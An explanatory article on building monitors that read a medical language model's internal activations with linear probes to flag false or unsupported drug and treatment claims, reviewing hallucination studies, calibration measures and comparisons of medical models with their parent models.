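# Using a medical language model's internal activations to flag unreliable drug and treatment claims

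## What it means to check a medical claim from inside the model

Medical language models answer clinicians' questions, summarize patient records and explain treatments. Most began as general-purpose models, which developers then trained further on medical material. Their grammar and tone can be the same whether or not the content is correct. A model may correctly tell a clinician that zolpidem, a sleeping pill, is indicated for insomnia. It could also write just as fluently that zolpidem is indicated for angina (chest pain caused by too little oxygen reaching the heart), which is false.

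The angina sentence is an illustration, not a recorded answer. It comes from a set of true and false drug statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compiled from DrugBank, a database of medicines, for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Each is a medical claim, meaning a single checkable statement about a drug, treatment, test or disease. A claim that a model states fluently but that is false, or unsupported by the source it should rest on, is usually called a hallucination.

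A lookup in a trusted reference will catch some unreliable claims. Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a claim is true from the numbers the model computes while processing it. If the probe's score falls too low, the monitor flags the claim for someone to check before anyone relies on it.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A drug name like zolpidem usually takes several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, so by a late layer the numbers for "angina" can reflect that "zolpidem" came earlier in the sentence. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model uses the last token's hidden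 state at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two 32-layer models in which each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. A twelve-token claim therefore produces 384 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers. A probe usually reads just one of these states, often the one at the last word or closing full stop, because it can contain information about the whole sentence. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are learned from labelled examples, without changing the language model. They define a direction in the space of hidden states, called the truth direction, and a claim's score is its position along that direction. The veracity signal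 is the pattern in the hidden states, if there is one, that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

A model's hidden states can hold information that its answer leaves out, partly because the model writes one token at a time and cannot go back. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". "Smallest" is a plausible next word, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but the sentence is then hard to finish correctly, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished it with a falsehood. The model can process the sentence as a whole only once it is complete. Its truth then matters for predicting what comes next, because a correction is more likely after a false statement and a related fact is more likely after a true one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes a mechanism for this. If true statements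 in the training text tend to appear near other true statements, a model that separates true from false will predict later text better. In a small artificial setting, this separation did emerge during training, some time after the model had memorised the individual facts.

Two papers from 2023 tested the idea on full-sized models. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model, on topics absent from its training data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark showed that a single linear direction in the hidden states of Llama-2, Meta's open model, is often enough to separate true statements from false ones. They also showed that pushing hidden states along this direction can make the model treat a false statement as true.

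### How a general model becomes a medical one

Adapting a model to medicine changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does, and so changes the hidden states a probe reads. Developers call this domain adaptation or, more loosely, medical fine-tuning. The general model they start from is the parent model. Most medical models combine two or more of the several adaptation methods.

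The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) defines continued pretraining as extending a model's original next-token training with text from a new field. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023), the standard example, trained Llama-2 further on 48.1 billion tokens: about five million full papers, 16 million abstracts, 46,000 clinical guidelines, and one per cent general text to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. This training rewards the model equally for predicting the next token of a sound paper and of a mistaken one.

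In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers and learns to produce similar ones. Those answers can come from another language model rather than from doctors. *MeditronFO* (2026), for example, fine-tunes five fully open models, plus Google's Gemma 3 for comparison, on answers written by gpt-oss-120b. Any uncaught mistakes in those answers become part of the training data.

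Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model towards the preferred one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Med42-v2*, Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 models on clinical data, then applied DPO in three rounds. The preference data covered general topics rather than medicine, and AI systems rather than humans judged the answers. The developers wanted, among other things, a model that would answer clinical questions that general models often decline. Answering these questions makes the model more useful, but it also removes refusals, one of the few outward signs of doubt a clinician might have noticed. The *Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B* model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes a similar approach by the company Saama AI Labs, which trained a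 Llama-3 model using medical instruction data and DPO.

MedGemma, Google's family of medical models built on Gemma 3, was trained differently. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter text model had no continued pretraining on medical text. Its medical training came afterwards, through distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, the model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities for each token, not only its final wording. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) adapts its base models by reinforcement learning alone.

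These differences matter when building a monitor, because a result on a model that was trained on 48 billion tokens of new text may not hold for one that only had its answering style adjusted, or vice versa.

### Scores that rank and scores that mean something

Two measurements recur in the literature on probes, and a probe can do well on one and badly on the other.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn true claim scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. Suppose a probe scores three true claims at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false claims at 0.6 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing all five by ten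 would leave it at 0.83, even though the scores, read as probabilities, would then give every claim less than a 10% chance of being true.

Calibration measures how closely a probe's scores match the share of claims that are true. Among the claims a well-calibrated probe scores at about 0.9, about 90% are true. Suppose a probe scores 100 claims at 0.9, of which 60 are true, and another 100 at 0.3, of which 25 are true. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by the number of claims in each group, is 0.175. This average is the expected calibration error, and by convention anything below 0.05 counts as good.

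A probe can rank answers usefully even when its scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted linear probes to four general open models of two to eight billion parameters to predict whether a given answer to a medical exam question was medically correct. On questions in textbook style, the mean AUROC was 0.775, which is useful for ranking but not strong. The mean calibration error of the raw scores across four writing styles was 0.341, so a clinician who read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would be badly misled.

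### Existence, carry-over and fact

Saying that a probe "works" on a medical model can mean at least three things, and readers can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

A refitted probe, meaning a new probe trained on the adapted model's own hidden states, can test whether that model has a veracity signal at all. An AUROC near 0.5 on claims not used in training would suggest that fine-tuning has erased the signal, or at least made it undetectable by that kind of probe.

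A carried-over probe, trained on the parent model and applied unchanged to the medical one, can fail even when the medical model's activations still distinguish true claims from false ones. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. In the parent model, true claims have a high first number and false claims a low one, so the probe learns to use the first number. If fine-tuning moves the difference to the second number, the carried-over probe does no better than chance, while a refitted probe would separate the claims as well as before. A bad score for a carried-over probe therefore doesn't prove that medical training destroyed the signal, but it does mean collecting labelled claims again to refit the probe, perhaps after every update of the model.

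Whether the signal tracks medical fact or only what the model has absorbed is the hardest of the three questions to test and the most important for patients. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell a representation of truth from one of what people commonly believe, because they used simple and uncontroversial statements. The distinction hardly matters for a fact like the capital of France, but it does in medicine, where accepted treatments get overturned.

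A model can pass on existence and carry-over and still fail here, as an invented case shows. Regulators approve a drug for heart failure in 2019 and withdraw the approval in 2025, after a larger trial finds no benefit. The medical model's training papers stop in August 2023, the cut-off Hernández Cano and colleagues give for Meditron's, and the parent model's text is older still, so both were trained only on favourable reports of the drug. On a large set of drug claims, a refitted probe reaches an AUROC of 0.92 and the carried-over probe reaches 0.90, so the signal exists and the old probe detects it. Yet both probes score "this drug is indicated for heart failure" near the top of the scale. The clinician gets no flag because the probes correctly detect what the model learned, and that information is out of date.

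The test results may not reveal the problem either. If the labels come from a reference as old as the training text, the outdated claim is labeled true, and the probe is scored as correct for not flagging it. If the labels are current, the probe is scored as wrong, but one error among a thousand claims barely changes the average score.

Labels can also cause problems because people assign them from their own knowledge, and a probe trained on them may reflect the labelling more than the model. The model's training data may never have mentioned the drug, for example. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who raise this problem, imitated that situation with made-up drugs and diseases ("Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia"). They found that probes built only to separate true from false often classified such claims as one or the other with high confidence. A high score can therefore mean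 that the claim is correct, that the model has learned a common error, or that the model has no information about the claim.

### Who can run such a check

A probe reads a model's hidden states, so whoever builds one needs either the model's weights or a supplier who provides the hidden states. Anyone can download the weights of Meditron, Med42, OpenBioLLM and MedGemma. A hospital that buys access to a closed model through an interface gets back only text, so the vendor would have to build the probe or give the hospital access to the model's internals. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sixteen open models and no proprietary ones, and they do not guarantee that their findings extend to other models.

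The restriction to open models means using models with less medical knowledge. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares Google's open medical models with its closed general ones on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The closed Gemini 3 Pro answered 95.1% correctly, against 85.3% for the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and 69.1% for the newer 4-billion-parameter version. The open models are also not ready for clinical use as released. Hernández Cano and colleagues recommend against using Meditron in medical applications without further adaptation and testing, including randomised trials. OpenBioLLM's card advises against any use in patient care or clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care).

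A hospital could partly work around a closed model's hidden activations by passing its answers through an open model and probing that one, since a probe can score statements a model reads as well as those it writes. The probe would then depend on what the open model has learned. If that model has learned less medicine than the closed one, the probe will miss some errors and raise false alarms about claims that were absent from the open model's training data. If the closed model's interface returns probabilities, the hospital could also ask the model whether its answer is correct and record the probability of "yes". In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, this method did about as well as the probe on the two larger models and somewhat worse on the two smaller ones.

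## Deciding which medical errors the monitor must catch

A probe can flag an error only if the model's hidden states differ between that error and a correct claim, and whether they differ depends on how the error arose. A model may state a wrong dose because its training text contained the wrong dose, because it had no dose to recall and produced a plausible number, or because the user's question contained the mistake. The output can be identical in all three cases. Most studies classify errors by what is wrong with the text, so the causes behind a measured error rate usually have to be inferred. *Med-HALT* (2023), presented as the first benchmark of medical hallucination, tested question-answering and recall. Later work on clinical notes, planted falsehoods and dosing covers more of the causes.

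### False beliefs and outdated ones

If training text repeatedly presents a false claim as fact, the model's hidden states can come to represent the claim as true. A probe that reads those states correctly will then not flag it. Adding the claim to the probe's training set with the label "false" may get the probe to flag that one claim, but a plain list of known errors would catch it with less work.

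The monitor has a better chance of catching errors about treatments that some papers in the training text supported and others rejected. The signal for such a treatment may be weaker, and the monitor could reasonably flag a middling score. It is unknown how often medical models hold settled false beliefs, because the main hallucination studies do not separate these from other errors.

Outdated knowledge has the same effect, as in the earlier example of the heart-failure drug. The 2026 review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that language models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training ended. A probe might help with the rare interactions, where the model has little information either way. It would not help with new guidelines, but if the developer publishes the training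 cut-off, a hospital can list the drugs whose guidance has changed since then and check every claim about them against a current reference.

### Inventions and planted falsehoods

A model may invent details when it lacks relevant knowledge. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* (2026), which used the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, several models made up drug names, dosages or adverse reactions when the questions were obscure or detailed. Such errors are a more promising target because a model probably processes the name of a drug that appeared thousands of times in its training data differently from one that never appeared, and a probe could learn that difference. The probe would need training examples of unknown drugs with a separate label to avoid the confident verdicts on made-up drugs that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found.

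Sometimes the false medical information comes from the user. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* (August 2025) describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave leading chatbots fictional patient scenarios that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They tested the chatbots first without guidance and then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. Without the warning, the chatbots routinely explained the non-existent condition in confident detail. The trade magazine Medical Economics (2025) reports that the six models tested did so in 50% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. The warning cut GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

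A one-sentence warning cannot teach a model which diseases exist, so in more than half of the cases where GPT-4o had accepted an invented disease, it probably already had some information that the term was odd. A probe on an open model might detect the same information while the model processes the question, before it writes anything. The warning could also have made GPT-4o more likely to question any term, including real ones, so a builder should test the probe on real but rare diseases as well as invented ones.

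In a second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, the team gave models prompts containing plausible falsehoods. According to Mount Sinai's release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the prompts included real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Professional clinical wording made the models easier to mislead. The release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, whereas Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives 20 models and over three million prompts.

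The milk advice contains only familiar words, so a signal for unknown terms would not catch it. A truth probe might, if the model has learned how doctors treat such bleeding. However, an authoritative note may shift the hidden states, and therefore the probe's score, towards acceptance. A remedy worth testing is to score the sentence both inside the note and alone, and flag it if the scores disagree.

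### Claims that contradict the record

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest manual check of notes written by a language model. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write up 25 primary-care consultations under 18 set-ups, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

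Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning something the transcript did not support, and 84 of those hallucinations were major. Fabrications accounted for 43% of the 191, and negations, which contradicted what the doctor or patient had said, accounted for another 30%. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

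A probe trained on general drug facts is poorly suited to catching errors about a particular patient, because whether a claim like "The patient takes metoprolol" is true depends on the patient. The model's activations could still contain the information a probe needs, since the model reads the patient's record first and each later token's hidden state can draw on it. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) ran discharge summaries through models with and without the hospital record, and found that the change in the models' predictions between the two runs was the most consistent sign of unsupported words. The probe should therefore read activations from the claim while the record is in the model's context, and its training labels should mark whether the record supports the claim.

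Models that judge text also seem to find errors more easily when they have a source. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, built 10,000 question-answer pairs from biomedical research abstracts. They had a model write a false answer to each question and kept mainly those that fooled at least one of three other models. They then asked a range of models to identify the false answers and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers flagged. Without the relevant passage, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hardest cases. Flagging every answer in an even mix of true and false ones would score 0.67. With the passage, GPT-4o's overall score rose to 0.877, and the average for the smaller general models rose from 0.533 to 0.784.

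### Advice that is wrong for this patient

A drug claim that is correct in general can be dangerous for a particular patient. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from real hospital records. Each question gives a patient's history and a timeline of test results, treatments and scans, and the model must pick the drugs, doses and routes that the clinicians ordered. The wrong options would suit a slightly different patient. For instance, amoxicillin-clavulanate is a sensible antibiotic for pneumonia, but not for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy.

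The strongest of 16 models in that May 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of drugs 46.1% of the time. Missing one drug out of several counted as a failure, so the other 53.9% is not a rate of harmful advice. In the mistakes that Chen and colleagues examined, the model either overlooked a fact stated in the record or failed to draw the clinical conclusion from the facts. *MDIA* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service that found a similar pattern. The system detected every medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9%, mostly because it applied guidelines without regard to the individual patient.

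Dosing questions are simpler because the packet states the rules. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, with five runs per question. On the 114 questions where the proposed dose broke the rules, the models approved it in 14.0% to 60.5% of cases. The newest model tested, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 14.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 22.8%. A low approval rate can reflect caution more than skill. Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest rate, but it also classified only 21.6% of the permitted doses as permitted.

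Asking such a model the same question again would expose few of its mistakes. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of repeated runs, but that answer was correct for only 54.8% of the questions. Stable errors are a good reason to look inside a model, but a probe may find nothing. GPT-4o-mini once approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg. It did not check the single dose, which was double the single-dose limit. If the model never compared the dose with that limit, its hidden states may contain no sign of a problem.

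For the monitor to catch an error, the model must also have learned the hazard involved. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests whether models spot risks to a particular patient from drug interactions, age, pregnancy, alcohol or poor kidney function. Qwen models with no extra training largely failed, while MedGemma did not. A probe on one of those Qwen models would probably find little information about these risks in its activations.

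### What the answer leaves out

A probe that scores claims is least suited to catching omissions, because a missing claim has no tokens and therefore no hidden states. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a model asked how penicillin treats strep throat answers that penicillin kills bacteria. This is true and would deserve a high score, but it leaves out most of the explanation. Incomplete answers were also the hardest for a model to detect by reading the text. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 54% of them, compared with 76.6% of answers with fabricated evidence, although the second figure is based on only about 50 examples.

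In the clinical notes, Asgari and colleagues counted 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. A hallucination was more likely to be major (44%) than an omission was (16.7%), but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. That is nearly two major omissions for every three notes and about one major hallucination for every five. A monitor that caught every hallucination in those notes would still have missed most of the major errors.

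When an answer about a drug leaves something out, it is often a warning. *MDIA* describes a request to translate a leaflet recommending loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is unsafe when diarrhoea comes with fever, so a faithful translation with no added warning would be dangerous. A builder could train a separate probe on whole answers labelled complete or incomplete, but it would work only if the model's activations encoded the omission. A checklist of what every answer about a drug must mention (allergies, interactions, kidney function, pregnancy) is easier to build and audit.

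### Why published rates differ so widely

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rate in the planted-term study reached 83%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the measurement, so a builder who uses a rate from the wrong kind of study will misjudge how many errors the monitor must catch.

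How often a model makes errors depends most on the task. A model summarising a transcript is given the facts, whereas a model asked about a made-up disease is being deliberately misled. Recommending treatment demands more than summarising, and in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), six models advising on acute stroke averaged 33.6% for hallucination and 38.5% for omission. Giving the same task to a team of cooperating agents lowered those figures to 20.6% and 24.5%. Changing only the prompt can also have a large effect. Across the same 25 consultations, GPT-4 made one major hallucination under the best prompt that Asgari and colleagues tried, and 25 when it first had to break the transcript into separate facts.

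Error rates also depend on what researchers count. The 191 faulty sentences in Asgari's study make up 1.47% of all sentences, but if each were in a different note, 42% of notes would contain one. A claim can also be unsupported by the record without being false. In the summaries used by Xiao and colleagues, experts marked 7.33% of the text written by doctors as unsupported, compared with 2.05% of the text written by a language model. The doctors may have known things about their patients that the record left out, so they had not necessarily made more mistakes.

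Raters agree more when they can apply a written rule. Kousar and colleagues had two people label the dosing questions using the drug packaging, and their agreement was 0.945 on kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2026), a study in Nigeria, clinicians rated the safety of health advice, and agreement was only 0.44 to 0.50. A probe trained on safety ratings like these would learn the raters' tolerance for risk as well as what is medically correct.

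Finally, a single hallucination rate hides severity. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol count equally, although a clinician would act on them very differently. The choice of questions can also strongly affect the total. In their orthodontics test, 45 of the 100 items name something that does not exist, and any substantial answer to those items counts as unsupported.

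### Which errors to give the probe

A builder should measure error rates on the hospital's own task and model, and record how severe each error is, before deciding what the probe should catch. The best targets for the probe are claims the model invents, made-up terms in the question, and contradictions of a record the model has just read. Outdated advice and known false beliefs are better caught with a current drug reference, and omissions with a checklist. Dosing arithmetic hardly needs a probe either, because ordinary software can compare a stated dose with the limit on the label.

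| Error type | Example | Measured frequency | Expected visibility to a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The model repeats a common error from its training text | Not measured separately | Very low; the claim scores as true |
| No knowledge, so the model invents | A made-up dose for an obscure drug | Seen in several models on a pharmacist exam; no rate given | Moderate, if the training labels include unknown drugs |
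| Contradicts or goes beyond the record | A note denies a symptom the patient reported | 1.47% of note sentences, 44% of them major (GPT-4; Asgari and colleagues) | Fairly good if the probe reads the claim with the record; poor without it |
| Ignores or misapplies facts about the patient | Approves 2,000 mg of paracetamol in one dose | 14.9% of prohibited doses approved by GPT-5.6-terra, 22.8% by GPT-5.4-mini (June 2026; Kousar and colleagues) | Uncertain; depends on whether the model made the comparison |
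| Repeats a planted falsehood | Explains a disease that does not exist | 50% to 83% across six models; GPT-4o 53%, or 23% with a warning (2025; Medical Economics) | Moderate for made-up terms, lower for plausible advice in clinical wording |
| Outdated knowledge | Follows a guideline replaced after training ended | Failures reported; no rate given | Very low; needs a current reference |
| Omission | Recommends loperamide without the warning about fever | 3.45% of transcript sentences, 16.7% of them major (GPT-4; Asgari and colleagues) | Very low for a probe that scores single claims |

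## Checking whether medical fine-tuning made the model more reliable

Medical fine-tuning may cause some of the errors a monitor must catch. If the medical model makes more mistakes than the model it was fine-tuned from, the simplest safety measure may be to deploy the original model instead. If it makes fewer, its remaining mistakes may differ in kind from the original model's, and the monitor's builder will need labelled examples from the medical model.

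### A fair comparison

Many published figures cannot show whether medical fine-tuning made a model more reliable, because they compare a medical model with a general model it was not built from. For example, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates on medical question sets of 44.6% for BioMistral-7B, 55.7% for Meditron-7B and 57.3% for PMC-LLaMA-7B, against 20.8% for the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three medical models were built from Mistral-7B, Llama-2 and the original Llama, respectively. These are all older than Llama 3.1, so the gap may mostly reflect improvements in general models rather than an effect of medical training.

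In a fair test, the medical model and its base model answer the same questions, each with the prompt that works best for it, and the difference in accuracy is reported with a confidence interval. Suppose both answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 650, only the medical model is right on another 70, and only the base model is right on another 50. The medical model scores 72% and the base model 70%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the result counts as a tie. The 50 questions that only the base model got right are worth examining separately, because fine-tuning made the model get them wrong, which makes them good test cases for the monitor.

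In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on ten medical language models, including versions of Meditron, OpenBioLLM and Med42. For each model and question set, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. They did not test Med42 on the medical knowledge questions because its developers had trained it on those question sets.

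With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.4% of the comparisons on medical knowledge, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. On questions about clinical notes, which are closer to hospital work, they won 26.7% and lost 56.7%. When the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the question set, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on medical knowledge, and nine in ten comparisons on clinical notes were ties.

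These safeguards change the result. With them in place and no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of the knowledge comparisons. They won 74.2% when Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any lead in raw accuracy as a win. Clinical-Camel-70B went from winning no comparisons and losing 36.4% to winning 54.5% and losing none, solely because its parent model had to use Clinical-Camel's prompt. On one question set, the prompts chosen for the two models differed only in their worked examples and the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

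Some of the losses were formatting failures, because the scoring required an exact match and marked an answer wrong if it named two options. When the researchers forced every model to pick one of the option letters, the loss rate on knowledge questions without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, while the win rate rose only from 9.0% to 16.9%. An answer that is medically right but badly formatted contains no false claim for a truth probe to detect, so a builder should count such failures separately.

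### Newer medical models against their parents

Later results are more favorable to medical training. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and scored them by win rate, which measures how a model does against the others in the test. Both sizes of MedGemma beat the Gemma 3 model of the same size. These results probably differ from those of Jeong and colleagues partly because Warner and colleagues left out older medical models as badly outdated. They also graded leniently, because they had noticed that medically fine-tuned models often gave the right answer in the wrong format.

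The results for their other pairs of models are less clear. They report a score of 0.517 for Ling Flash 2.0 and 0.552 for its medical version, AntAngelMed, but a table in the same paper lists the scores as 0.487 and 0.489. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its parent, Qwen3 235B, on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but well above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

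*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,089 published cases, revealing the history and images step by step and scoring each diagnosis from 0 to 2. MedGemma had a visible advantage over its parent model at 4 billion parameters but only a small one at 27 billion. The larger version got 6.61% of diagnoses completely right, compared with 5.79% for its parent, a difference of about nine cases. It showed no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

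*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, May 2026) compared 16 general and medical models of up to 8 billion parameters. It matched models by family and size, which is looser than pairing each medical model with the model it was fine-tuned from. For example, it compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral 7B, but Jeong and colleagues list version 0.1 as BioMistral's parent. It also used one fixed prompt for all the models. On 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so only the Qwen3 gap among the three MedQA gaps in the table below is distinguishable from noise.

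| General model and medical version | Measure | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | Win rate over 19 benchmarks | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B | Win rate over 19 benchmarks | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | Diagnosis score, 0 to 2 | 0.435 | 0.485 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B | Diagnosis score, 0 to 2 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MedQwen2.5 7B | Accuracy on 100 MedQA questions | 0.49 | 0.52 |
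| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 8B Biomedical | Accuracy on 100 MedQA questions | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meditron3 8B | Accuracy on 100 MedQA questions | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Fewer studies compare how often a medical model and its parent model hallucinate. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 newer models on 131 prompts that had reliably made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate, and used a team of AI agents to judge the answers. MedGemma did better than its parent, Gemma 3, in all seven error categories, including false or outdated facts, fabricated citations and unsafe recommendations. It still hallucinated on 65.1% of the prompts, but because the prompts were chosen for causing hallucinations, this is not a good estimate of the rate in everyday use. The automated judge was also right on only 81.9% of a labelled test set.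 The comparison covers one pair of models and a small set of prompts, but it is the most direct evidence so far that medical training can reduce hallucination.

### Whether the answers hold still

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change, which matters because clinicians see individual answers. To measure this, Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 exam questions in ten ways. They kept the 1,761 rewordings that passed automated checks and a clinician's review for unchanged meaning. At least one rewording changed the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 15% to 37% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset.

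Medical fine-tuning made no consistent difference to how often models changed their answers when questions were reworded. Seven matched pairs of models, tested on two datasets, gave fourteen comparisons, and only one was statistically significant. In that comparison, MedQwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 13% of MedQA rewordings, against 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is weak evidence of harm, because fourteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.7 false positives on average even if fine-tuning had no effect. With about 100 questions in each dataset, the study could also have missed modest effects in either direction. Higher accuracy did not guarantee stability either. The biomedical version of Qwen3 had the best MedQA accuracy of all 16 models but also the largest share of questions where at least one rewording changed its answer.

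A medical model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 91 five-option questions about hormone disorders in children. The best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, got 35% right. It scored 35% again after trivial changes to the prompt's wording, but chose the same option as before on only 64% of the questions. Meditron3-8B gave no output with the reworded prompt. Switching to a different graphics card and software version also changed the answers, while accuracy again remained stable.

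D'Amario and colleagues did not test the parent models, so their results can't show whether medical training caused any of this. Either way, a builder should settle on one prompt and software version before collecting labels for a probe, because a label for last month's answer may not fit the answer the model gives today.

### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning can add errors, and the best-studied cause is training on facts the parent model had not already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 each general-knowledge question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

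The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown examples. For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, since the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing those facts from the training set also worked.

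*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and looked for the cause. When a Qwen model was trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts held back from training peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. The drop therefore came from training on unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

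Kaplan and colleagues tested whether models forget facts during fine-tuning because they lack the capacity to store more. They taught a model which countries various invented places belong to, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Learning a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about codes lowered it by at most four. This suggests that the forgetting comes from interference between similar facts rather than a lack of capacity. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so an update that puts Bergadena in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. In their mathematical account, the risk of forgetting a stored fact depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it, so doubling the overlap would do as much harm as quadrupling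 the number of facts.

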